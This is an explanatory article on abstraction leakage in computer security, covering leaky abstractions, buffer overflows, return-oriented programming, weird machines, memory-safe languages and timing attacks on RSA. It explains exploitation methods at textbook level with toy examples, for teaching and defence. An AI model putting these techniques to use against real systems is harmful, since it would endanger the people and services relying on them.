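# Abstraction leakage: how details left out of simplified models of complex systems are exploited

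## What an abstraction leaves out, and why attackers look there

An abstraction is a description of a system that includes some of its properties and leaves out the rest. An underground railway map, for example, shows the order of the stations but leaves out most of the distances between them, so it works well for passengers but misleads a visitor deciding whether to walk. Engineers need abstractions because nobody can keep every detail of a computer or an airliner in mind at once.

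Abstraction leakage occurs when a simplified description of a system leaves out a detail that still affects the outcome. In everyday programming, the result is usually a slow or broken program. The harm is greater when an attacker searches for the omitted details, or when people rely on the description for their safety. Abstraction leakage occurs in programming languages, processors, software that checks mathematical proofs, airline pilots' handbooks, and the text that AI models write while working on a task, which developers read to monitor the models.

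Computer engineers stack abstractions in layers. Each layer is a level of description that rests on the one below, and people who work at one layer can mostly ignore everything beneath it. A typical stack, from the top down, is as follows.

| Layer | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Application, such as a web browser | The program's code and working data |
| Programming language | Memory addresses, and the machine instructions that a compiler (a translating program) makes from the source code |
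| Operating system | The sharing of one disk, one memory and one set of processors among many programs |
| Instruction set: the documented interface of a processor, with its instructions and their results | How the processor carries out each instruction, and how long that takes |
| Processor, or more exactly its microarchitecture: the way a particular chip carries out the instruction set | Caches (small, fast memories with copies of recent data) and predictors (circuits that guess which instruction comes next) |
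| Circuit | The voltages and electric charges that stand for 0 and 1 |

### From slow programs to attacks

Programmers first wrote about leakage as a problem of speed. In his 1992 paper *Towards a New Model of Abstraction in Software Engineering*, Gregor Kiczales of Xerox PARC argued that in practice the workings behind an interface show in a program's performance, although textbooks taught that a good interface hides them. He said programmers know this and adjust their code accordingly. Embedded Artistry, a site for developers of embedded software, quotes the paper at length in a commentary.

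In a conference talk, Kiczales (1994) gave the example of building a spreadsheet with a window system, which lets a program put boxes on the screen that show text and respond to clicks. A spreadsheet is a grid of such boxes, so a programmer should be able to make most of it by opening a hundred small windows. The interface allows this, but the result will probably be too slow to use, because the makers of window systems nearly always expect a program to open only a few windows and let each one store a lot of data about itself. Kiczales called this kind of choice a "mapping dilemma": any decision the makers choose will make some programs run well and others badly, and programmers can't change it through the interface even though it affects their programs. The programmer ends up opening one big window and writing a private window system inside it. Kiczales had similar problems when writing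 a version of the programming language CLOS. A version could fit in 10 to 20 pages of code, but Kiczales's ran to 350 because it had to be fast, and Kiczales blamed a couple of hundred of those pages on problems of this kind.

Kiczales proposed giving each module a second, separate interface through which programmers could adjust how the module works. The talk also included film of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in the wind in November 1940. Its engineers had used a model of bridges that left out motion.

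The popular name for the problem came ten years after the paper, from the programmer Joel Spolsky's essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002). His law states that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." Spolsky's main example is the pair of protocols that carry most internet traffic. The lower one, IP, sends data in small packets that can vanish or arrive out of order. The upper one, TCP, checks what has arrived, resends missing packets and restores the order, so an email program can treat the connection as a reliable pipe. But TCP can't get data through a cut cable, and if the network hub is overloaded, everything arrives slowly. In both cases, someone who wanted to treat the connection as a pipe has to think about packets after all. Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning."

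Critics soon noticed that the law's wording is vague. A former Microsoft Office developer, writing on HackerNoon, agreed with the principle but found the law hard to disprove, because any abstraction without leaks can be dismissed as trivial and "to some degree" covers almost anything. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the objection that the law is "overly dogmatic". The proposed counterexample is software for arithmetic on very long numbers, which gives the same results whatever multiplication the processor has built in.

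The complaint is fair to Spolsky's sentence as written, but the idea becomes testable once someone names the property at stake and the observer. Long-number arithmetic gives the same product on every machine, but the time it takes can depend on the numbers. The computer scientist Aslan Askarov recalls in the lecture *Reflections on security by design* (2025) that Paul Kocher demonstrated timing attacks in 1996 on RSA, an encryption method that uses long secret numbers as keys. The counterexample therefore holds if the observer only wants the product, but not if an eavesdropper can time the calculation. A useful law must also be falsifiable, and claims this specific can turn out false. The security researcher Thomas Dullien proved in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* that an attacker who can flip any one bit of memory gains no advantage against one version of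 a small password server.

Nobody in Spolsky's essay profits from a leak. The attacker enters with Frank Piessens of KU Leuven, who argued in *Security across abstraction layers* (2020) that a reader can often understand what an application does from its source code alone, but that many of its security problems make sense only across several layers. Piessens's term is "layer-below attack": an attack on one layer that uses implementation details of a layer beneath it. The paper's opening page, which Askarov reproduces, sorts the most important examples into four kinds:

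- Memory corruption takes over a program written in a language such as C by relying on how the compiler, operating system and hardware arrange memory.
- Side-channel attacks read secrets from a measurable effect of a computation, such as its duration, that the interface does not mention.
- Attacks on cryptographic protocols break a supposedly secure connection through mistakes in the software that implements it.
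- Software-based fault injection uses a malicious program to push hardware outside its safe operating conditions, so that data changes when it should not.

Attackers look below an abstraction because defenders tend to reason only at its level. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) identifies three gaps where attackers find openings: between a specification (an exact statement of what a system must do) and the code that implements it, between source code and the compiled program, and between that program and its execution on a real machine. SHA-3, a method for computing short fingerprints of data, has an excellent reputation among cryptographers, but its most widely used implementation contained a simple memory error that let attackers forge fingerprints and even run their own code. A researcher named Domas explored the gap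 between program and machine by building a tool that searched for the instructions x86 processors respond to, and found some that were previously unknown.

### A map from detailed states to simple ones

A little mathematics makes "leaving out details" exact. Let c be a detailed state of a system: everything about it at one moment, at the lower layer. An abstraction is a map, α, that takes each detailed state to a simplified one, α(c). The abstraction is correct if, for every c that it covers,

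α(detailed step(c)) = simplified step(α(c)).

Simplifying the real system's state after it takes a step gives the same result as simplifying the state first and then taking the step in the model.

In a counter with eight wires, for example, a voltage below 2 volts counts as 0 and one above 3 volts counts as 1, so the wires together represent a number from 0 to 255. The detailed step is whatever the electronics do in one tick of the clock. The simplified step is to add 1, going back to 0 after 255. If the simplified step always gives the same number as the detailed step, anyone can predict the numbers without knowing the voltages.

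Dullien applies this sort of map to software, mapping the states of a processor to the states of the program the developer meant to write. One intended step usually takes many machine instructions, and Dullien sets aside the harmless states in between as "transitory". The equation applies once the step is complete. The map is also partial, meaning many processor states correspond to nothing in the intended program.

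The equation guarantees correct predictions, but security requires more. Abstractions fail in two ways that matter to an attacker. First, an outsider may be able to tell apart detailed states that α merges. On the counter's wires, 3.9 volts and 4.4 volts both represent a 1, but if the difference depends on a secret, someone with a voltmeter can read the secret even though the counter counts correctly. Second, the system may reach a detailed state that α does not cover, such as 2.5 volts on a wire, and the simplified description then no longer predicts anything. Dullien calls the software equivalent a weird state. The processor keeps running, and an attacker who can steer the resulting unintended computation has what security researchers call a weird machine.

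### A password check that gives away its letters

Suppose a password consists of eight lowercase letters. There are 26^8 = 208,827,064,576 possibilities, and if a program returns only "right" or "wrong", an attacker seems to have no better method than trying them one by one.

A natural way to write the password check is to compare one letter at a time and stop at the first mismatch, which saves a little time. A guess with the right first letter therefore takes slightly longer to fail than one with the wrong first letter. An attacker who can measure the difference tries all 26 letters in the first position, keeps the one that took longest to fail, and moves on to the second position. Each position takes at most 26 guesses, so an eight-letter password takes at most 8 × 26 = 208. At one guess every three seconds, this search would take about ten minutes, while trying every possible password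 would take almost 20,000 years.

The check has no bug in the usual sense, since it never accepts a wrong password or refuses a right one. α maps every refusal to the same event in the designer's model, but an attacker can still tell refusals apart by how long they take. Comparing all eight letters before answering removes this particular difference.

The Tenex operating system had a password check with the same flaw, and attackers could exploit it without a clock. *Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes the attack. Tenex divided memory into blocks called pages. When a program touched a page that did not exist, the system reported this to the program, even if the access happened while the operating system was performing a service for it. One such service compared a password character by character and, after a mismatch, waited three seconds before refusing, to slow down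 guessing. An attacker could place a guess so that its first character was the last one on a page and the next page did not exist. If that character was wrong, the service refused the guess. If it was right, the service tried to read the second character from the missing page, and the attacker received the report. The attacker could then shift the guess by one place to find the next character.

Lampson gives an average of 64n tries to guess a password of n characters, each drawn from 128 possibilities, instead of 128^n/2. For eight characters, that is 512 tries instead of the roughly 36 quadrillion the designers were counting on. Lampson attributes the oversight to the interface of a Tenex service being more complex than it looked. The designers thought of two possible answers, success and bad password, but the service could also report a missing page.

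### Why correctness passes down and secrecy need not

Testing the answers of either password check would find nothing wrong, for a general reason. A program meets a specification when the specification allows everything the program can do, a standard relation that computer scientists call refinement. Suppose a device holds one secret bit and its specification permits it to output either 0 or 1. A version that always outputs the secret bit meets this specification.

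| Secret bit | Outputs that the specification permits | Output of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The specification permits every output in the last column, so the program is correct, but it also reveals the secret. An onlooker who sees a 1 can infer the secret because this program outputs a 1 with only one of the two secrets, whereas the specification allows a 1 with either.

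The refinement paradox is that an implementation can satisfy its specification and still leak a secret that the specification protects. Correctness here means that no individual run of the program does anything forbidden, so an implementation that keeps only some of the permitted runs is still correct. Secrecy depends on the runs as a group, because every output must also be possible with a different secret. Discarding runs can remove the only other run that would produce the same output. Part of the problem is that when a specification allows either of two behaviors, its author may mean that the programmer is free to choose one, or that an observer must be unable to predict which will occur. Ordinary refinement does not distinguish between these meanings. Secrecy therefore needs its own requirement, that two runs which differ only in the secret look the same from outside, and engineers have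 to check it again at each layer.

Compilers have the same problem. Böhme cites work by D'Silva and colleagues on standard optimisations that provably preserve a program's results but can still undo its security. One of them deletes any write to memory that no later instruction reads. A programmer may overwrite an encryption key with zeros after use, but because nothing reads the zeros, the compiler can delete that write and leave the key in memory for anyone who later gains access to it. The correctness proofs do not catch this because they describe the state of the program and omit the state of the underlying machine.

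### Threat models

Whether two states look the same from outside depends on who is observing them. A threat model describes what an attacker can see and do, and the security researchers David Basin and Srdjan Capkun, whom Askarov quotes, argued in 2012 that nobody can evaluate a system's security without one. What attackers can see determines which states merged by the map α they can tell apart, and what they can do determines which uncovered states they can bring about. For example, the letter-by-letter password check is safe against an attacker who sees only the text of its replies, but not against one who can also time them precisely.

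*Recent Developments in Low-Level Software Security*, a 2012 survey, discusses Baltopoulos and Gordon's principle that a programmer should be able to judge a system's security from the source code alone. According to the survey, whether the principle holds depends on what attackers can do. It holds for any safe programming language if they can only send input to the program, but typically fails completely if they can load their own machine code into the system. Even when attackers can only send input, the principle holds only if they cannot time the replies, since a safe language does not stop a password check from finishing early.

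Assuming the strongest imaginable attacker usually works, but a weaker attacker can sometimes learn more. Askarov gives an example from work with a colleague, Chong. Suppose retired managers must learn nothing new, and a company's system sends a manager an employee's salary, then sends the same figure again after the manager retires. A manager with a perfect memory learns nothing from the second message, but one who has forgotten the salary does.

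More often a threat model fails because its designers did not think of a channel. Askarov's lecture includes a 2011 experiment in which researchers inferred keystrokes from the vibrations of typing, picked up by a smartphone on the same desk. In another experiment, from 2017, Ney and colleagues synthesised a strand of DNA that took over the computer analysing it. They had added the necessary flaw to the analysis program themselves, so the experiment shows an unexpected route of attack, not a weakness in the published program.

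A formally verified system can still leak secrets, because its proof also relies on a threat model. Böhme describes seL4, a small operating-system core of 8,700 lines of code with 200,000 lines of proof, including a proof that information could not flow where the security policy forbade it. A few years later, the Spectre attack extracted secrets through small differences in execution time, which that guarantee did not cover. One response is to add the missing detail to the interface, as in leakage contracts, which state what each processor instruction may reveal. Kiczales had rejected documentation alone as a fix for slow programs, arguing that knowing about a bad decision does not change it. Documentation is more useful for protecting secrets, because a programmer who knows that an instruction's duration depends on its data can keep secret data away from that instruction.

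## Buffer overflows: memory the programming language does not describe

A buffer is a block of memory where a program holds data, such as a name typed by a user. A buffer overflow happens when the program writes more data than the block can hold and the excess goes into the memory after it. This is the classic form of memory corruption, which Piessens classifies as a layer-below attack.

Buffer overflows occur mainly in programs written in C or its descendant C++. When a C programmer declares an array of eight characters, the language defines what happens if the program reads or writes any of those eight elements, but not if it tries to access a ninth. Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, point out that a compiler may translate such an access into anything, including an error or an infinite loop. In practice, compilers nearly always produce code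 that reads or writes the memory past the end of the array.

In terms of the map α, the program has then reached a detailed state that the simplified description does not cover. An attacker can still predict what it will do next by studying the compiled program, which shows what the compiler did and how it arranged memory. The programmer who blogs as nelhage argues that you have to look underneath C's abstraction to exploit an overflow, or even to understand how anyone could.

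### Overwriting a neighbouring variable

Suppose a C program keeps a user's name in eight bytes of memory, at addresses 1000 to 1007. The next byte records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 for no and any other number for yes. The programmer forgot to check the name's length, so the program copies the name one character at a time until it reaches the zero byte that C uses to mark the end of a piece of text.

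| Address | Purpose | After "Ada" | After "Priscilla" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1007 | Name | Ada, then a zero | Priscill |
| 1008 | Administrator? | 0 | 97, the code for "a" |

"Priscilla" has nine letters, so the last one overwrites the administrator byte. The letter "a" is stored as 97, which is not 0, so Priscilla is now an administrator. No line of the program gives her that status. Someone reading the source code would see no connection between the two variables, because C does not specify that they are adjacent in memory.

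### Overwriting the return address

An attacker can do more by changing where the program goes next. When one function calls another, the processor stores the location to return to, called the return address, in an area of memory called the stack. The called function's own arrays are also on the stack, just below the return address. C programmers can normally assume that a function returns to the place that called it, and nothing in the language lets them see the address.

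*Low-Level Software Security by Example* (Erlingsson, Younan and Piessens) works through a function that joins two pieces of text in a 16-byte array. The first piece is "file://" in both runs below.

| Position on the stack | Purpose | Second piece is "foobar" | Second piece is "asdfasdfasdfasdf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0–15 | The array | file://foobar, then a zero | file://asdfasdfa |
| Bytes 16–19 | A bookkeeping value | Unchanged | sdfa |
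| Bytes 20–23 | Return address | Unchanged | sdf, then a zero |

When the function finishes in the run on the right, the processor reads "sdf" and the zero as an address and jumps to it. Arbitrary letters will probably just crash the program, but an attacker would choose bytes that form a useful address.

Crandall and Oliveira (2012), in *Holographic Vulnerability Studies*, describe an overflow as a fracture in interpretation, in which the same bytes are part of a web request at one layer and a return address at another. In their example, a web server stores each request in a 512-byte buffer. A normal request leaves the return address intact, which reveals only that the request ended before reaching it, a small fraction of one bit of information. An over-long request sets all 32 bits of the address.

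### From injected code to borrowed code

In the simplest version of the attack, the input contains machine instructions and a false return address that points to them. The processor then runs the attacker's code because it does not distinguish bytes that arrived as data from bytes that came with the program.

The internet worm of 1988 spread partly by overwriting a return address in fingerd, a common network service. The attack depended on the VAX computer and one operating system. Erlingsson and colleagues note that on other popular systems it only crashed the service, because their instructions and memory layout were different. The Blaster worm used the same technique in 2003 and affected a majority of internet users. The vulnerable code copied text with a hand-written loop instead of a library function known to be risky, which is one reason reviewers and automatic tools had missed the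 flaw.

Operating system developers responded by making memory either writable or executable, but never both. An attacker can still write instructions into the stack, but the processor will not run them.

Attackers then turned to code that was already in the program. At first they pointed the return address at a whole library function. Return-oriented programming, which Hovav Shacham popularised in a 2007 paper and Dullien calls a re-invention, uses much smaller pieces called gadgets. Each gadget is a run of a few instructions that ends in a return instruction. A return takes the next address off the stack and jumps there, so an attacker who controls the stack can string gadgets together.

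For example, suppose a program happens to contain these three gadgets at different places:

- Gadget P takes the next number off the stack and puts it in register A (a small store inside the processor), then returns.
- Gadget Q doubles register A, then returns.
- Gadget R prints register A, then returns.

The attacker fills the stack with the address of P, the number 21, the address of Q and the address of R. The program prints 42, although its programmer never wrote anything that doubles 21 and prints the result. The rule against executing data does not block the attack, because every instruction that runs is part of the original program. Crandall and Oliveira add that later versions of the attack use jumps or calls instead of return instructions.

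### Defences underneath the language

Other defences also leave C as it is and change how compiled programs run. A stack canary is a value placed between a function's arrays and its return address. Extra instructions check it just before the function returns and stop the program if it has changed. An overflow that runs from an array up to the return address overwrites the canary first. The classic example is StackGuard, from 1998. But a canary does not protect data that an overflow reaches before the canary, which could easily include Priscilla's administrator byte. It also does not protect other pointers on the stack, such as the pointer to error-handling code that the Code Red worm overwrote.

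Address space layout randomisation puts the stack, libraries and other memory regions at unpredictable addresses. An attacker who doesn't know where a gadget is can't write its address. The defence weakens if the attacker can read memory, because the addresses stored there reveal the layout. Dullien doubts that adding more randomisation helps much in that case, especially against someone who attacks the same program repeatedly.

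Control-flow integrity limits where the program may jump. The compiler works out which destinations the source code allows for each jump, and the program checks each jump against them as it runs. This can block a chain of gadgets, since the original program would never return to most of those places. It can't block Priscilla's promotion, where the program follows a normal path but reads a wrong value. Paykin and colleagues cite a result by Hu and others that such attacks, which change only data, can carry out any computation if the program has enough points of entry.

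Many of these defences work by halting the program, so an attacker who only wants to take a service offline may still succeed. Dullien recommends defences that detect corrupted memory and stop the program quickly, whatever the attacker planned to do next. If a defence blocks only one technique, the attacker may have to develop a replacement only once, because it can be reused on the same target.

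### Weird machines

Dullien's formal account explains why a replacement so often exists. It describes the program the developer meant to write as an *intended finite-state machine*, which is a set of states and rules for moving between them when input arrives. The real program imitates this machine on a general-purpose processor, and the weird states are those in which the imitation has failed.

In a weird state, the program's own instructions operate on data they were never meant to handle, and each further input triggers more of these operations. The inputs therefore work like instructions for a computer that nobody designed, called the weird machine. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine. The term "weird machine" goes back to the researcher Sergey Bratus, and Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces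 it to a talk that described advanced exploitation as finding such a machine inside the target and programming it through crafted inputs.

The password server from Dullien's proof shows how this works. It stores up to 5,000 pairs, each made of a password and a secret, and both are 32-bit numbers. Anyone who submits a stored password gets the matching secret, and the server deletes the pair. The security property is that an attacker who sends n messages can do no better than guess at a victim's randomly chosen password:

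P(attacker obtains the secret) ≤ n / 2^32.

Dullien then lets the attacker flip one bit of memory, at any time and anywhere outside the registers. One version of the server stores its pairs in a linked list, where each record has three cells that hold a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The attacker adds and removes pairs until one of the attacker's records sits directly before the victim's in memory. The attacker then flips a bit to add 1 to the address that points to the attacker's record, so the server starts reading that record one cell too late.

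| Cell in memory | What the server should read it as | What it reads it as after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's password | Password | Skipped |
| Attacker's secret | Secret | Password |
| Address of the next record | Address | Secret |
| Victim's password | Password of the next record | Address |

The attacker submits their own secret as if it were a password. The server finds a match, prints the next cell and deletes the record. The deletion writes a new address into the record's third cell, which now holds the victim's password, so the address overwrites the password. The attacker knows what the new address will be, submits it as a password and receives the victim's secret. The server has run only its own instructions in their proper order, so control-flow integrity would not have detected the attack.

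The version that Dullien proved safe keeps its pairs in a plain array, with no addresses to corrupt. A flipped bit there can change a password or a secret, set either to zero, or give two pairs the same password. An attacker without the bit flip could get equally far by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, and 10,000 extra guesses among 2^32 possibilities have about a two in a million chance of success. The program can therefore enter a weird state, such as two pairs sharing a password, without being exploitable.

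The linked list is meant to make the server faster, and any programmer would consider it a harmless choice. Dullien concludes that programs become exploitable at a much lower level of complexity than people think. Experts have often misjudged whether a flaw is exploitable. Much of the security community thought certain flaws in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache were useless to attackers until someone exploited them.

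### Exploits as a failure of compilation

Dullien's intended machine is a mental model that developers rarely write down. Paykin and colleagues replace it with the source code, since a language with exact rules already determines what a program can do. Their approach comes from *secure compilation*, the study of whether security properties still hold after a compiler translates a program.

Let V be a piece of source code and V↓ its compiled form. A context is whatever surrounds the code, such as the rest of the program or a person sending it input. C[V] is V running in the context C, and B stands for behaviour. A low-level context A is an exploit of V if there is no source-language context C such that

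B(C[V]) ↦ B(A[V↓]),

where the arrow means that the behaviour on the left translates into the behaviour on the right. In other words, the attacker has made the compiled code do something that no surroundings written in the source language could make the original do. The weird machine of V is the collection of all such behaviours.

The definition also covers exploits that don't involve memory. In one of the paper's examples, the source program takes a user's number and looks up that user in a database. The compiled program accepts any text and pastes it into the database query. An attacker who types a condition that is always true gets the whole table, while the source program can return only one user. This is SQL injection, a common attack on websites. The letter-by-letter password check also has an exploit under this definition if low-level contexts can measure time and source-level ones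 can't.

Programmers can also use the definition to test repairs. For example, suppose a language has no negative numbers and a one-line program in it outputs x. The compiled program stores x as an ordinary integer, so an attacker can pass in −5 and make it output a negative number. A programmer might add a check that skips the output when x is negative, but this leaves an exploit because the source program always outputs something and the compiled one can now output nothing. If the check outputs 0 instead, no exploit remains.

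An older standard, *full abstraction*, requires that if no source-language context can tell two pieces of code apart, no low-level context can tell their compiled versions apart. Any low-level context that can do so counts as an attack. Paykin and colleagues think this definition of an attack is too broad. Their counterexample is a C function that reads two neighbouring 32-bit numbers as one 64-bit number. The result depends on the order in which the compiler placed the two numbers, which C programs are not supposed to be able to detect, so the function violates full abstraction. But a legal C program could produce the same output, and they decided "after some debate" that this was not an exploit.

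Their own definition, in turn, can miss what most people would call an attack. Consider a login function with the password "weird" written in its source code. A guess of eight characters fills the guess's array, and its closing zero spills over into the memory reserved for the password. The program then loads the password over that zero. With no zero left to mark the end of the guess, the program prints the password as well when it shows the wrong guess in an error message. Full abstraction counts this as an attack, but their definition doesn't, because a source-level context could print the word "weird" itself.

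The disagreement depends on the threat model, because seeing "weird" on the screen reveals the password only to an attacker who hasn't read the source code. If the program instead loaded its password from a protected file, the main definition would also count the attack.

### Memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language repairs the abstraction itself by defining what happens when a program tries to go past the end of an array. Usually the program must stop with an error, and the compiled version has to follow that rule. Java has long worked this way. Rust, a newer language, does too, but it also offers low-level control similar to C's, so programmers can use it to write operating systems. They can mark blocks of Rust code as "unsafe" when they need operations the compiler can't check, such as communicating with hardware.

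The best large-scale evidence comes from Google's Android. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. The absolute number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not fall just because other flaws became more common.

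Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. An estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, and people have had longer to find flaws in the older code. Still, 5 million lines would contain about 5,000 flaws at the C and C++ rate, so Rust's rate would be much lower even if the estimate were off by a large factor. Rust also seems to save work. Google's developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and code review took about 25% less time.

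The one flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust, in an image-decoding library called CrabbyAVIF. Google fixed it before any public release. It would not have been exploitable on most Android devices, because Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which crash any program that touches them. Only about 4% of the Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, and Vander Stoep says even this code has proved less prone to such bugs than C or C++. He also argues that fewer flaws make the lower-level defences stronger, since attackers often need to chain several flaws to get past them.

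### Vulnerabilities recorded in 2026

The number of known software flaws of all kinds has meanwhile risen sharply. Software makers and researchers record them in a public catalogue, where each gets a CVE number. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

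Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The share has fallen even though the number of exploited flaws has grown. The Next Web reports from VulnCheck's study of the first half of 2026 that this number rose by 10% over the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

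Google's figures show a steeper rise in exploitation, from an average of 10.5 newly exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). VulnCheck's 1.4% would come to more than 100 a month, so the two organisations must define "exploited" very differently.

These totals don't separate memory errors from other flaws, and the evidence on how much attackers rely on memory errors is mixed. Google's Project Zero team tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a fix exists. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* page, the overwhelming majority of those are memory-safety bugs. But *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), an analysis from the security vendor Securin, found that memory corruption was six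 times rarer among 1,654 flaws with weaponised exploits than among 186 flaws discovered by AI. These findings can both be true, because zero-days are a small and select group, and a flaw can have a weaponised exploit long after the software's maker has published a fix.

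## Timing attacks: secrets read from how long a computation takes

The letter-by-letter password check is vulnerable to a timing attack, which recovers a secret by measuring how long a computation takes. Researchers have also used timing attacks to extract keys from encryption software, including software written to resist them.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program without letting it pass on the data it works with. Suppose a company runs someone else's program on its confidential accounts, and the program's owner uses the same computer. The operating system can stop the program from sending the owner messages or leaving files for them, but Lampson listed less obvious routes. The program could encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could hold a certain file open or leave it closed, and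 the owner could check by trying to open it. It could also switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which the owner would notice as changes in the computer's speed. This last signal is noisy, but a suitable code can get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

Lampson called such a route a covert channel, meaning one "not intended for information transfer at all". He proposed letting the customer decide in advance how much load the program puts on the system, which the operating system would enforce by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lampson admitted that this could be inefficient and suggested that some customers might accept a small leak instead. Steven Lipner argued in a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, that each program would need a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity. He doubted that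 this was possible, because users also have a sense of time outside the system, and he expected an unreasonable loss of speed.

Lampson's untrusted program leaks on purpose. Paul Kocher showed that an honest encryption program can leak its whole key by accident.

### Kocher's attack

Kocher released a preliminary draft in December 1995 to warn others quickly, announcing it in a message titled *Announce* (1995). The full account followed in 1996, when Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, described attacks on several widely used methods. In RSA, the owner of a key decrypts a message y by computing

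y^x mod n,

where x is the secret key and "mod n" means the remainder after division by the public number n. Since x can be hundreds of digits long, multiplying y by itself x times would take forever. Programs use a shortcut called square-and-multiply. They start with 1 and read x in binary from the left. For each bit they square the result so far, and if the bit is 1 they also multiply it by y. For x = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the steps are as follows.

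| Bit of x | After squaring | After multiplying by y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | y |
| 1 | y² | y³ |
| 0 | y⁶ | Skipped |
| 1 | y¹² | y¹³ |

For x = 13, or 1101 in binary, the program does four squarings and three multiplications. For x = 8, or 1000, it does four squarings and only one multiplication, so it finishes sooner. The total time seems to reveal only how many 1s the key contains, since 11 (1011) and 14 (1110) take as many steps as 13. Kocher noted that one might intuitively expect attackers to learn little more than this.

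The attack recovers the order of the bits from another detail, that multiplying some numbers takes slightly longer than multiplying others. An attacker who knows y and the first few bits of x can repeat the calculation up to that point and find the two numbers the program will multiply next if the next bit is 1. The attacker can then work out which messages would make that multiplication slow. If those messages take longer to decrypt, the program must be doing the multiplication, so the bit is 1; otherwise it is 0. The attacker then uses the same measurements to find the next bit.

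One slow multiplication is hard to see among hundreds of others, so Kocher used statistics. The total time T for one message is

T = e + t₁ + t₂ + … + t_w,

where t₁ to t_w are the times for the w bits of the key and e is measurement error. These times are nearly independent, so their variances (a measure of how much they differ from message to message) add up. The attacker guesses a bit, calculates how long that step should take for each message, and subtracts this from the measured total. A correct guess removes one step's variance. A wrong guess subtracts an unrelated number, which adds variance. With ten steps of variance 1 and no measurement error, the variance of 10 falls to 9 after a correct guess and rises to 11 after a wrong one.

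Kocher tested this attack on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120 MHz Pentium. A full calculation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.000235 seconds. With 250 timings, the variance test correctly distinguished the right guess from a wrong one in 88% of trials. The attacker can recover from an occasional mistake, because after a wrong bit all later predictions are meaningless and the variance stops falling, which shows that an earlier guess was wrong. The attack finds the key without solving the mathematical problem that is supposed to protect it.

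Random delays are a weak defence because attackers can average them out. The number of measurements they need grows with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, 1,000 timings break a system whose durations have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second raises the number of timings needed to about 10 million, which is still small by cryptographic standards.

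Kocher recommended a technique called blinding. Before decrypting, the program picks a fresh random number r and multiplies the message by r^e, where e is the public half of the key. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power x gives back the original number, so

(r^e · y)^x = r · y^x (mod n),

and dividing by r gives the right answer. The attacker still sees how long the calculation took but no longer knows which numbers went into it, so the predictions fail.

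### A private key taken over a network

Many developers ignored timing attacks because they associated them with smartcards and assumed that a busy web server would hide such small differences in timing. *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) reported an attack that extracted the private key of a web server using OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library.

An RSA key's public number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and anyone who finds q can work out the private key. For speed, OpenSSL calculated with p and q separately. This defeated Kocher's original attack, but it also made the timing depend on q. OpenSSL's method of multiplication sometimes needs an extra subtraction at the end. For an input g, the chance of this is

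(g mod q) / 2R,

where R is a fixed power of 2. The chance rises as g approaches q from below and drops sharply once g passes it, so two inputs on opposite sides of q take noticeably different times.

This lets an attacker find q one bit at a time. Suppose q is 13 (1101) and the attacker knows that its first bit is 1. The attacker times the inputs 8 (1000) and 12 (1100). Both are below 13, so the times are similar, and the second bit must be 1. The attacker then times 12 (1100) and 14 (1110). These are on opposite sides of 13, so the times differ, and the third bit must be 0. For a real key, the attacker needs only the first half of q's bits, because a known algorithm can calculate the rest.

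Brumley and Boneh's server was in another building about half a mile away, behind three routers. A typical attack on a 1,024-bit key took about 1.4 million queries and around two hours. The attack also worked between two virtual machines on one computer, which are supposed to be isolated from each other. OpenSSL and several other libraries then switched on blinding by default, which reduced speed by 2% to 10%. In 2005, Schindler and Koç made the attack on unprotected versions more than ten times as efficient.

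Layers below the source code strongly affected these timings. When Brumley and Boneh added six instructions that did nothing to a test program, the time difference for one bit of q changed from negative to positive, partly because the code now sat at different places in memory. They concluded that passing a timing test is poor evidence of safety, since even a small patch can create a leak.

### Constant-time programming

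Blinding relies on the algebra of methods such as RSA. A more general defence is constant-time programming, which means writing code whose duration does not depend on secrets. It can still depend on public information, such as the length of a message. Programmers follow three rules:

- Never use a secret to decide which instructions run next, since the two paths may take different times.
- Never use a secret to choose a memory address, since data in a cache arrives sooner than data from main memory.
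- Never give a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs, which on many processors includes division.

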